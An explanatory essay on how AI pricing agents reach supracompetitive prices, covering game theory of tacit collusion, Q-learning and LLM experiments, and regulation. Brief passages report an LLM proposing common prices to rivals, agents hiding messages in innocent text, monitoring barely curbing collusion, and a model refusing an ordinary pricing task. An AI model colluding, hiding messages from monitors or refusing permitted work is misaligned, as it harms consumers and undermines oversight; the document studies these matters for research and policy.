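# Collusion among AI agents in markets where it is legal and observed

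## What collusion means when software sets the prices

A pricing agent is software that chooses a firm's prices, bids or quantities with little or no human approval of each choice. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing software for decades, but firms now leave far more of the decision to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have since adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

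The concern is that agents working for rival firms will charge more than competition would allow. US law has long addressed this by banning agreements between competitors to raise prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) illustrates the ban with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern, consider raising their prices together, and drop the plan because it is illegal. Software can raise prices without such an agreement. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two managers who each adopt a learning program to set prices, neither knowing that the other has done the same. Profits dip while the programs experiment, then rise as prices do. Both managers keep the software, though they have made no agreement and anyone can see their prices online.

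### A market with two sellers

Much of the research on this problem uses one small simulated market. Calvano and colleagues built it for learning algorithms, and Fish and colleagues adopted it for language models. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls it the field's standard benchmark. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses a four-firm version with language models from four providers, but the two-firm version is enough to illustrate the problem.

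Two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both firms set a price at the same time. Customers then buy from firm 1, buy from firm 2, or buy nothing. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and earns $(p_1 - 1) \cdot q_1$. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The 2 is the quality of each product. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option of buying nothing, which has quality 0 (and $e^0 = 1$). The 0.25 measures how different the two products are in customers' eyes; the smaller it is, the more customers a small price cut will move. The 100 only sets the scale, so that $q_1$ reads as a number of customers out of a hundred. Economists call this logit demand. Its useful property is that customers drift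 towards the cheaper seller smoothly, where in the simplest textbook model they would all switch at once.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives two benchmark prices. The competitive price, about 1.47, is the market's one-shot Nash equilibrium (often written "Bertrand–Nash" in the literature), where neither firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single period. It is well above the cost of 1 even without collusion, because the products differ and each firm has some customers who prefer its version. The monopoly price, about 1.93, maximises the two firms' joint profit.

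Both firms prefer the higher price because, under the formula, they earn more when both charge it. When both charge 1.47, each sells to about 47 customers and earns 22.3 per period, and about 6 of the 100 customers buy nothing. When both charge 1.93, each sells to only about 36 customers but earns 33.7. About 27 customers then buy nothing, and the rest pay more.

The collusive price is hard for firms to reach and to maintain. A firm that moves from 1.47 to 1.93 on its own loses most of its customers to its rival, and its profit falls from 22.3 to 11.8. Once both firms charge 1.93, each can earn more in the current period by cutting its price. The most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which earns that firm 41.2 and leaves its rival with 20.1. A departure from the collusive price is called a deviation. A firm that cared only about the current period would always deviate, so the high price can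 last only if something beyond the current period discourages deviation.

Calvano and colleagues also supply a yardstick that most later experiments borrow. They take the average profit per firm, subtract the competitive profit, and divide by the gap between monopoly and competitive profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

A value of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. In the two-firm market, agents earning 28 each would score one half.

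### High prices and collusion

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive price, whatever the cause. In the two-firm market, that means any price above 1.47. Collusion is a narrower term, which Harrington defines as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. He insists that high prices alone are not collusion. For example, firms might lobby the government for a price floor and then charge supracompetitive prices with no scheme among themselves. Software can also set high prices by mistake.

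In Harrington's simplest example of a collusive strategy, a firm starts at the high price and stays there as long as every firm has always priced at least that high. If any firm has ever gone lower, the firm following the strategy charges the competitive price from then on. If both firms in the two-firm market have been following this rule at 1.93, a firm that deviates gains about 7 in one period and then gives up about 11 in every later period, because its price cut leads the rival to charge low prices. Whether deviating is worthwhile depends on how much the firm cares about later profit. Harrington compares the arrangement to a self-enforcing contract, since no court enforces it and each firm must find it worthwhile both to comply and to carry out the punishment.

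Other researchers define collusion differently. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) bases its definition on coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms, so collusion that breaks no rule would be a contradiction in terms. Harrington's definition avoids this problem because it does not depend on the legal regime, which makes it better for studying collusion that the law allows. It also fits collusion that predates modern antitrust law. Representatives of Pope Paul II and the King of Naples agreed to restrict competition in alum more than four centuries before the United States passed the Sherman Act in 1890.

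Collusion can happen with or without communication, and it is explicit when it rests on communication or agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recounts the CMA's 2016 finding that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In that case people made the agreement, but AI agents can also communicate with each other directly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the AI-testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, had proposed common price levels to rival agents in a simulated business called Vending-Bench. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Ghaemi, 2025) describes a covert form, in which agents hide their messages inside innocent-looking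 text. This is also explicit collusion, because the agents still communicate.

In tacit collusion, firms or their agents do not communicate, but observe what their rivals charge and react. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which may use a side channel, from tacit collusion, which uses only public information in the market. The distinction is not entirely clean, since a firm can raise its price specifically to invite its rival to follow. It is still workable for experiments, because if agents can reach each other only through their prices, any collusion between them is tacit.

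### What the agents observe

Harrington divides a pricing agent into a pricing rule, which assigns a price to each situation, and a learning algorithm, which revises that rule based on the profit the rule brings.

The simplest agents only follow a fixed rule. A seller might instruct its software to match the cheapest rival but never go below cost plus ten per cent. Such an agent observes whatever its author connected it to and never improves on its instructions. A summary of a 2023 roundtable at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, noted many examples of these non-learning pricing algorithms. They can collude if someone writes the punishment into the rule. Harrington considers the harder question to be whether agents can *learn* to collude.

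Q-learning is the method that researchers have studied most in this connection. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and price, and each entry is a running estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. Calvano and colleagues gave their agents 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, so a situation was simply the pair of prices that the two firms had charged last time. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the agent updates the one entry it has just used:

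$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit it earned, and $s'$ the situation that followed. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience displaces old. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's; Calvano and colleagues mostly used 0.95. The agent picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest entry. It has no prior knowledge of demand, and it treats the rival's last price as just another part of the situation. Learning is slow because the agent updates one entry at a time. In a typical configuration, the agents took about 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which is one reason to doubt that firms would use exactly this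 method.

A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, needs no such practice before it can set prices. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, each firm's agent received a fresh written prompt every period. The prompt gave the unit cost, a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, and advice against pricing above a certain ceiling. It also included up to 100 periods of history, covering every firm's prices and the agent's own sales and profit. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the researchers had it write down plans and insights, which they pasted into the next prompt. They also asked it to explain its reasoning, in a text known as a chain of thought, before naming a price. They did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its competitor was a computer. Both Q-learning agents and language models have reached prices well above 1.47 under these conditions.

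Commercial software draws on richer data. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists prices, volumes, inventory and customer responsiveness among the inputs. But access to rivals' past prices matters most for collusion, because an agent can punish a price cut only if it can detect it.

The kinds of agent also differ in what an outsider can inspect. Someone with access to a fixed rule can read it line by line. An analyst can use a Q-learning agent's table of numbers to work out its response to any price. A language model produces prose, but experiments are needed to determine how far that prose explains its prices.

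### Legal in three different ways

"Legal collusion" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI agents often slide between them.

The most common case is tacit collusion that no law prohibits. As Harrington reads US law, supracompetitive prices and collusion itself are legal, but the process of agreeing to collude is not. Courts look for evidence of communication. Two firms that reach a price of 1.93 by exchanging messages therefore break the law, but two agents that hold the same price only by watching each other's prices may not.

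Collusion can also be legal by exemption. A legislature may exempt an industry from the ban, or allow cartels that register with an authority. A milder, temporary form of exemption appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) recounts how competition authorities set out conditions under which firms could cooperate to maintain supplies of essential goods without attracting enforcement. Firms under an exemption can talk openly, but they can also lose the exemption, whereas firms that collude tacitly never needed to ask for one.

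Most experiments take place in settings with no rule on collusion at all. No competition law protects simulated customers, and the instructions that Fish and colleagues describe don't ban coordinating with rivals. Of the three kinds of setting, this is the weakest guide to real markets. A language model's training data probably includes a good deal of text about price-fixing, so a prompt that leaves the subject out is not quite the same as a world in which price-fixing is allowed.

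Private rules can also forbid collusion that the law allows, so calling collusion legal leaves open whose rules are meant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the case of an online marketplace whose terms forbid sellers and their agents to collude on price. Each sales agent learns from experience that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its increases, and prices rise without the agents communicating. This conduct breaches the marketplace's terms even though a statute might not prohibit it.

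### Observation without a penalty

Collusion that is legal carries no legal penalty, but it can still be monitored. In their survey of anti-collusion tools, Idowu and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which means observing actions, communications, transactions or logs for signs of collusion, from sanctions, which are penalties that follow once someone has detected and established it. The CMA does both. It screens markets for suspicious patterns, including algorithmic collusion, and can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover under UK law. A screen can flag a pair of prices regardless of what produced them, but the CMA can impose a fine only if there has been an infringement.

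The OECD's 2026 paper lists three requirements for coordination: a common understanding, a way to monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and credible punishment of those who do not. Here, rivals sustain collusion by monitoring each other and punishing defectors with a price war. This differs from monitoring by an authority, a platform or a researcher, whose sanctions are meant to break up collusion. Rivals and an authority can use the same public price feed for their monitoring.

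Early evidence suggests that outside observation does little to restrain agents when no sanction is attached. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or their thoughts generally reduced collusion only marginally.

A legal but monitored setting is a market in which collusion carries no legal penalty and someone outside the colluding firms observes it. For example, both agents in the two-firm market may charge 1.93 without exchanging messages, while a competition authority records every price. The authority may be quite sure that the agents are colluding, but it cannot fine anyone for it.

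Should we expect the agents in such a market to collude, or is collusion only one of several possible outcomes? What does observation change if the observer imposes no penalty? What can a regulator do about high prices it can see but cannot punish?

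## Whether collusion is a dominant strategy

The argument for expecting pricing agents always to collude in a legal but monitored market is that two firms together earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. No law penalises them for charging the monopoly price, and an observer who cannot impose a sanction does not reduce their profits. On this argument, each agent should charge the monopoly price whatever the other does.

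The final clause makes this a claim about a dominant strategy, which is one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. An equilibrium is a weaker condition. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, but it is not a dominant strategy, because a driver is better off on the right where everyone else drives on the right, as in France.

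Whether collusion is a dominant strategy or only an equilibrium affects how a regulator can stop it. If it were dominant, an agent would collude whatever it believed about its rivals, so a regulator would have to change how profitable collusion is. If it is only an equilibrium, each agent colludes because of what it expects the others to do, and a regulator can also try to change those expectations. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* calls reasoning agents "predisposed" to collude and describes collusion as "a stable attractor under profit maximization". Neither phrase implies dominance, because agents can be drawn to an equilibrium that is not dominant.

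### One period

In a single period, collusion is a dominated strategy, the opposite of the argument's conclusion. Each cell of the table shows firm 1's profit, then firm 2's, in the two-firm market.

| | Firm 2 charges 1.93 | Firm 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges 1.93** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Firm 1 charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

If firm 2 charges 1.93, firm 1 earns about 3 more by charging 1.47 than by charging 1.93 as well. If firm 2 charges 1.47, firm 1 earns 10.5 more by charging 1.47 than by charging 1.93. The same is true for firm 2, so charging 1.47 is the dominant strategy for both. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns 22.3 when both charge 1.47 but would earn 33.7 if both charged 1.93.

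Collusion may well be legal and observed in these markets, but that doesn't make it a dominant strategy. A fine for collusion would lower the profit from charging 1.93. Removing the fine only restores the payoffs in the table, where undercutting is already more profitable. For collusion to be the best choice, something has to make undercutting less profitable.

### Many periods

Repetition can do that, because a price cut today can cost a firm its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose both firms follow Harrington's rule: charge 1.93 until someone goes lower, then charge 1.47 for good. Write $C$ for the profit from colluding (33.7), $N$ for the competitive profit (22.3) and $D$ for the profit from the best one-period cut (41.2, at about 1.66). With a discount factor of $\delta$, colluding for ever is worth $C/(1-\delta)$. Cutting the price now is worth $D$ this period and $N$ in every later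 one. Colluding is at least as good if

$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{D-C}{D-N} \approx \frac{7.4}{18.9} \approx 0.39.$$

Above that threshold, neither firm gains by breaking the rule, so collusion is an equilibrium. The punishment is also credible, because 1.47 is the one-shot equilibrium price.

The threshold discount factor of 0.39 is low. At 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues mostly used, colluding forever is worth about 675 and cutting the price about 465. If the only reason to discount were a 5% annual interest rate, a period would have to last about 19 years for the discount factor to fall to 0.39. Language models also seem to respond to patience in the direction the formula predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents sustained supracompetitive prices and short-sighted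 agents did not.

Collusion is not a dominant strategy, because it earns less than charging 1.47 when the rival always charges 1.47. Against such a rival, an agent following Harrington's rule opens at 1.93, earns 11.8 in the first period, sees the low price and charges 1.47 from then on. Opening at 1.47 would have earned it 22.3, so the rule costs it 10.5. An agent that stays at 1.93 forgoes 10.5 in every period.

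Undercutting isn't dominant either once the game repeats. Against a rival that follows Harrington's rule, an agent that always charges 1.47 earns 36.8 in the first period and 22.3 in each later one, when it could have earned 33.7 in every period. If the agent is patient enough to collude, its best reply to this rival opens at 1.93, while its best reply to a rival that always charges 1.47 opens at 1.47. The agent must choose its opening price before it sees anything its rival does, so no strategy is best against both rivals, and the repeated game has no dominant strategy for agents this patient.

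### Many equilibria

The monopoly price is also only one of the prices that patient firms can sustain. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises the family of results known as the folk theorem: any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The firms must be patient enough, and how patient depends on the price. In the two-firm market, the same calculation gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.10 for a shared price of 1.60, 0.22 for 1.75 and 0.48 for 2.00. Two patient firms could sustain 2.00 indefinitely, even though it is above the monopoly price and slightly less profitable. Charging 1.47 for ever is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.

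So the theory allows collusion without predicting it. Idowu and colleagues write that collusion is an equilibrium in repeated games under certain conditions. Agents also face a problem that the two-price table leaves out. There is only one way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but there are many with a full range of prices, and agents that cannot talk have to settle on one of them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* gives this as a reason why people have generally considered tacit collusion hard, and treats success in the pricing game as more sophisticated than cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

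The same paper records the objection that agents in these simulations may be exploiting the equilibrium structure of the test without having a general disposition to collude. It replies that real markets have additional features that help agents coordinate, such as predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors. That may be right, though real markets also have shifting costs and new entrants. Either way, the dispute is about which equilibrium agents will reach.

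If both firms know when the market will close, collusion is no longer an equilibrium at any discount factor. Suppose the market will close after period 100. Both firms undercut in period 100 because there is no later collusion to protect. They also undercut in period 99, because period 100 will be competitive whatever they do. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This argument requires each firm to be sure that the other reasons this way. If a firm suspects that its rival will hold 1.93 until someone cuts, it does better to hold that price too until the final period and undercut then. So even with a known last period, always undercutting is not a dominant strategy over the whole game.

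An uncertain end is much less damaging to collusion than a known one. If the market may close after any period, the effective discount factor is the original one times the chance that the market continues. With a discount factor of 0.95, collusion at the monopoly price remains an equilibrium even when the market is slightly more likely to close after each period than to continue. Every simulation ends, so it matters whether the agents know when it will end.

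### Why colluding can look like the obvious choice

The opening argument does establish that collusion gives the two firms the highest combined profit, so a single owner of both would choose the high price. Separate owners would choose it only if each cared about the other's profit or had some reason to act as if they did.

Collusion can also be risk-dominant, a term easily confused with "dominant". The risk-dominant equilibrium of two is the one an agent would pick if it thought its rival equally likely to follow either. Suppose an agent and its rival are each choosing between Harrington's rule and always charging 1.47. Mutual collusion is then an equilibrium at discount factors as low as about 0.21, because the only price cut available is the less profitable one, to 1.47. It becomes risk-dominant at about 0.54. Between those figures, collusion would hold if it got started, but an agent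 with no idea what its rival will do should charge 1.47 from the start.

At 0.95, an agent that opens at 1.93 risks losing 10.5 in a single period if its rival always undercuts, but stands to gain about 215 over the life of the market if its rival follows the rule. It should try the high price if it thinks there is even a 5% chance that the rival will cooperate. This is probably as close as the repeated game gets to supporting the claim that agents will collude whatever the others do. The calculation overstates the case for collusion, though, because it allows the rival only two strategies. A real rival might aim for 1.75 or ignore the first few high prices, and the agent would then need more than one bad period to learn how the rival behaves.

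### A contract that a court would enforce

Collusion is a dominant strategy only if an outside penalty falls on the firm that undercuts. Suppose the two firms sign an agreement under which a firm pays $F$ for each period in which it charges less than 1.93. If its rival charges 1.93, a firm that undercuts earns $36.8 - F$, which is less than the 33.7 it would earn by charging 1.93 once $F$ exceeds about 3. If its rival charges 1.47, it earns $22.3 - F$ by undercutting, which is less than the 11.8 it would earn by charging 1.93 only once $F$ exceeds 10.5.

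If the penalty is above 10.5, charging 1.93 is the dominant strategy in each period considered alone. This threshold is the same whether the firm pays its rival or a third party, and it rises only to about 10.7 if the firms can choose any price. If the penalty is between 3 and 10.5, both firms charging 1.93 is an equilibrium even in a single period. But both firms undercutting and paying the penalty is also an equilibrium, because neither wants to be the only one charging the high price.

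Strict dominance requires a larger penalty when firms compete over many periods. A rival could respond to undercutting with high prices and to compliance with low ones, and a firm facing such a rival might gain by undercutting even if it had to pay a penalty of 11. A penalty above 25, the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the table, rules this out. Few firms would need a penalty that large, because a rival that behaved this way would be sacrificing its own profits.

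Legality matters most when it makes a collusive agreement enforceable. Lifting a ban on collusion removes the penalty for colluding but doesn't change the incentive to undercut. Enforcing the agreement penalizes undercutting, which can reverse that incentive. A legislature can permit cartel contracts without requiring courts to uphold them, though courts in some countries once did. Enforcement doesn't help tacit collusion, because two agents that reached 1.93 by watching each other's prices have no agreement on which either firm could sue. If the contract were enforceable, a public record of prices would also give a firm the evidence it needs to collect damages.

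Software might partly replace a court in enforcing collusion. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, cite theory in which players choose contracts or programs that depend on what the other players have chosen. In an example they take from Moshe Tennenholtz, each player submits a program that reads the rival's program before it acts. A firm could submit a program that charges 1.93 if the rival's program is an exact copy of itself and 1.47 otherwise. If both firms submit it, they collude in a single period without a court, and a firm whose rival submits something else avoids the 10.5 loss. This program is still not dominant, because the rival might submit a different program that cooperates only with its own copies. Both firms would then charge 1.47, when a small change to either program would have brought 33.7.

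### Choosing a rule instead of a price

A firm that installs pricing software chooses a rule and leaves it in place for a while, though it doesn't usually let rivals read the code. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, treat the choice of rule as the strategy. In their model, two sellers each pick an algorithm that sets a price in response to the other's price. The algorithms react almost instantly, so only the prices they settle on matter for profit. From time to time, one seller can replace its algorithm, and it can first work out the rival's by trying a few prices.

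In this model, competitive pricing does not last. Suppose seller A's algorithm always charges the competitive price. When seller B next revises its algorithm, it can install one that matches whatever A charges. B loses no profit for now, because both still charge the competitive price. When A next revises, it faces a rival that will match a high price, so A also installs a matching algorithm, one that starts at a high price. With two possible prices and standard forms of demand, Lamba and Zhuk prove that the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome. With more prices, both sellers earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

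Collusion is not a dominant strategy, even though they call it "inevitable." The profits in the two-firm market show why. Each entry below is a firm's profit once prices have settled, assuming that two matching algorithms start at the high price.

| The firm's algorithm | Rival always charges 1.47 | Rival always charges 1.93 | Rival matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always charge 1.47** | 22.3 | 36.8 | 22.3 |
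| **Always charge 1.93** | 11.8 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| **Match the rival** | 22.3 | 33.7 | 33.7 |

Matching is never worse than always charging 1.93, and it keeps a firm from being stuck alone at the high price. But no strategy is best against every rival strategy, because a firm earns more by undercutting a rival that always charges 1.93.

Whether collusion is inevitable also depends on how the model defines equilibrium. Lamba and Zhuk mainly study Markov perfect equilibria, in which a seller responds to the rival's current algorithm and ignores past behavior. When they let sellers respond to history as well, there are many more equilibria, and either collusion or conflict can last. The main result also assumes that a seller who is indifferent between two algorithms picks the one its rival prefers, which real competitors may not do.

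### Speed and commitment

Brown and MacKay start from data on allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones' price changes and charged less for identical products. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

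They use a model to explain how such differences can raise everyone's prices. In the two-firm market, suppose that firm 1 sets its price weekly and firm 2's software always responds almost at once with its most profitable price. Firm 1 knows that raising its own price will raise firm 2's, so its best choice is about 1.64, and firm 2 replies with about 1.54. Firm 1 earns 23.7 and firm 2 earns 29.5, both above the competitive profit of 22.3. Brown and MacKay estimate that this kind of competition raised average prices in the market they studied by about 5% and profits by 10%, compared with all five retailers setting prices at the same time.

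No firm punishes another here, so by Harrington's definition this isn't collusion. It may even make collusion harder. If firms earn more when cooperation breaks down, $N$ is higher in the threshold formula and the punishment for a price cut is milder. But a regulator who sees two prices above 1.47 could easily mistake the result for collusion.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a firm with a fast algorithm that keeps the same pricing rule over many periods. Its slower rival cares only about profit in the current period, so the two firms can't sustain the usual collusion of a repeated game. Their worked example uses a separate market, where the competitive price is 1.00 and the joint-profit price is 2.00. The algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and answers any other price with its most profitable reply, which usually means undercutting.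 The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15 and could earn the same with its best alternative, but the model assumes that it charges 2.15. The algorithmic firm earns 1.21, more than the 1.00 it would get as an equal member of a cartel.

This brings one firm close to a strategy that works regardless of what the rival does. If the rival keeps charging 1.00, an algorithm that responds instantly also charges 1.00 and loses nothing. But the rule is not dominant, because against a rival that would charge 2.15 no matter what, the algorithm could earn about 1.44 by charging 1.38, and it forgoes that profit to keep its threat in force.

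This argument depends on whether the rival believes the algorithm will stay as it is. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, identifies credible short-term commitment as essential to the results in Brown and MacKay's earlier work. A firm can rewrite its software at any time, and it has a reason to when its rule charges 1.93 but 1.38 would earn more. Brown and MacKay answer that firms rarely reprogram their pricing tools, and that vendors sell them on the promise that firms can "set it and forget it". In the worked example, either speed or commitment alone raises prices by only 5% and 14%, while both together, at their maximum, raise them by 93% and 115%.

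The advantage also depends on being faster than the rival, so a rival that buys equally fast software removes it. The equilibrium is unique only because the model fixes in advance how the algorithm punishes disobedience; with other punishments there can be several equilibria. The rival must also understand the rule it faces, at least in the basic model. This requirement is less of a concern in a later version of the paper, where Brown and MacKay report simulations in which a rival that learns its prices quickly reaches the same outcome.

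High prices can also arise without this kind of commitment. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) obtains them with firms that treat the rival's price as outside their influence and never learn the rival's strategy.

### High prices without threats

The pricing rules described so far react to a rival's price, often to punish the rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied learning algorithms that look harmless and concluded that banning threats would not restore competition.

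An algorithm has no regret if, over many periods, it earns on average almost as much as the best single price would have earned against its rival's actual prices. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes this as a relaxed form of rationality that simple algorithms can achieve. In the basic model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, production costs nothing, prices range from just above 0 to 1, and the buyer always buys from the cheaper seller. Competition should push prices almost to zero.

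Now suppose one seller uses a no-regret learner and the other draws a new price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each period. The random seller never reacts to the learner's prices, so it cannot threaten the learner. If the learner charges $x$, it wins with probability $1-x$ and earns $x(1-x)$ on average. This is highest at $x = 1/2$, so the learner learns to charge about that much. The learner then earns about 0.25 per period and the random seller about 0.125, so the buyer pays about 0.375 on average for something that costs nothing to make.

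A better-chosen distribution of random prices works better. In numerical work with 100 possible prices, the best distribution gave the learner the same expected profit at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, so the learner can be steered to the top of that range. There it sells rarely but at a high price, while its rival sells often at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price.

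Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that this can be an approximate equilibrium in the choice of algorithm, even when both sellers choose at the same time. The learner must then meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, meaning that it could not have done better by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Neither seller can then gain much by switching to any other algorithm.

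It is still only an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. If a rival always charged 0.50, a seller would do better to charge just under 0.50 than to price randomly. If both sellers use mean-based learners, a common type of no-regret algorithm, their prices eventually fall to the competitive level, although the proof's upper bound on the time this takes is extremely large even with twenty possible prices. Both sellers then earn almost nothing, and either would gain by switching to well-chosen random prices. High prices therefore require the two sellers to take different roles, and the model doesn't determine which seller takes which role.

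There are several reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly profit, and the figure of three quarters comes from computation. Total demand is fixed, so high prices never drive buyers away, unlike in the two-firm market. Each seller also sees the full spread of prices its rival draws from, not just the price posted that day. The competitive benchmark is also open to question. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot be relied on to reach a one-shot Nash equilibrium in every game, and argue against using that equilibrium as the general standard for competition between algorithms. They also cite work in which learners do reach it in simple price competition, so the objection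 is weaker for the markets discussed here.

It is also debatable whether threats are absent. Once the learner has settled at 0.98, the random seller could take every sale by charging 0.97, and for a while it would earn far more than 0.37. Holding back makes sense only because the learner would cut its own price in response. Nobody designed that response as a punishment, and the learner would react the same way to any change in its sales prospects, but it deters a price cut much as a threat would. The price record also clearly shows the random seller passing up profit, which is what regret-based audits look for.

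## How AI pricing agents come to charge high prices

Two pricing agents can benefit from a collusive equilibrium only if they can find it. In the experiments described here, nobody told the agents to collude, and most of them could learn about their rivals only from past prices. Many still ended up charging well above the competitive price. Some learned from experience that price cuts backfire, while others started with a high price and hardly changed it.

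### Learning from profit alone

A Q-learning agent can learn to keep prices high because its update rule values each price by the profit it earns now plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. Suppose both agents in the two-firm market have been charging 1.93 and one cuts its price to 1.66. It earns 41.2 that period instead of 33.7. Suppose its rival then prices low for one period, so that both earn 22.3 before returning to 1.93. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's total discounted profit is about 672 if it makes the cut and 675 if it stays at 1.93, so one period of low profit is enough to outweigh the gain from cutting.

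The agents have to discover by trial and error how a rival responds to a price cut. Early in a run, both choose prices at random, so a price cut has no consistent effect on the rival's next price. As random choices become rarer, each agent faces a rival whose price depends on last period's prices, and its estimates begin to reflect that. This is partly why the agents in Calvano and colleagues' study needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn.

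The agents usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and far above the competitive one. Two agents earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competition, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises the continuing dispute over whether such agents are really punishing each other or have just stopped experimenting too soon.

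These Q-learning agents cannot read instructions, so nobody could have told them about a rule or an observer. A ban on collusion would affect them only if fines reduced their profits.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared margins before and after stations adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that they found margins rose in markets with two stations after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software merely helped a station judge demand, a lone adopter should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the programs were responding to each other, though it doesn't show how. The researchers had to infer adoption dates from sudden changes in how stations priced, and they could not inspect the software. The stations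 were also subject to German competition law and had to report their price changes to a public authority, so margins rose while the authority could see the prices.

Evidence from other industries is weaker than the evidence from petrol stations. Fish and colleagues cite Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may also differ from non-adopters in many other ways.

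### Wording and the fear of price wars

Q-learning agents are slow to train, and competitors can exploit them once they are trained. Language models need no such training, and Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether these models would also set high prices.

The researchers first tested five models in a market with no competitor, reasoning that a model that cannot price as a monopolist is a poor test of pricing against a rival. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended early because the model refused to continue, in one case citing the risk of manipulating prices or taking advantage of consumers.

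In the main experiment, the researchers put two GPT-4 agents in the two-firm market and gave them one of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to make maximising long-run profit their top priority and to explore different pricing strategies. The first also told them not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive options for gathering data, and said that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each prompt and measured the last 50 periods of each run.

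Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Under the second, the average price was about 1.69 and each firm earned about 28.6, which captured a little over half of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. Under the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit came close to the maximum. Neither prompt mentioned coordination, a rule against it or anyone watching, and the agents could not send each other messages.

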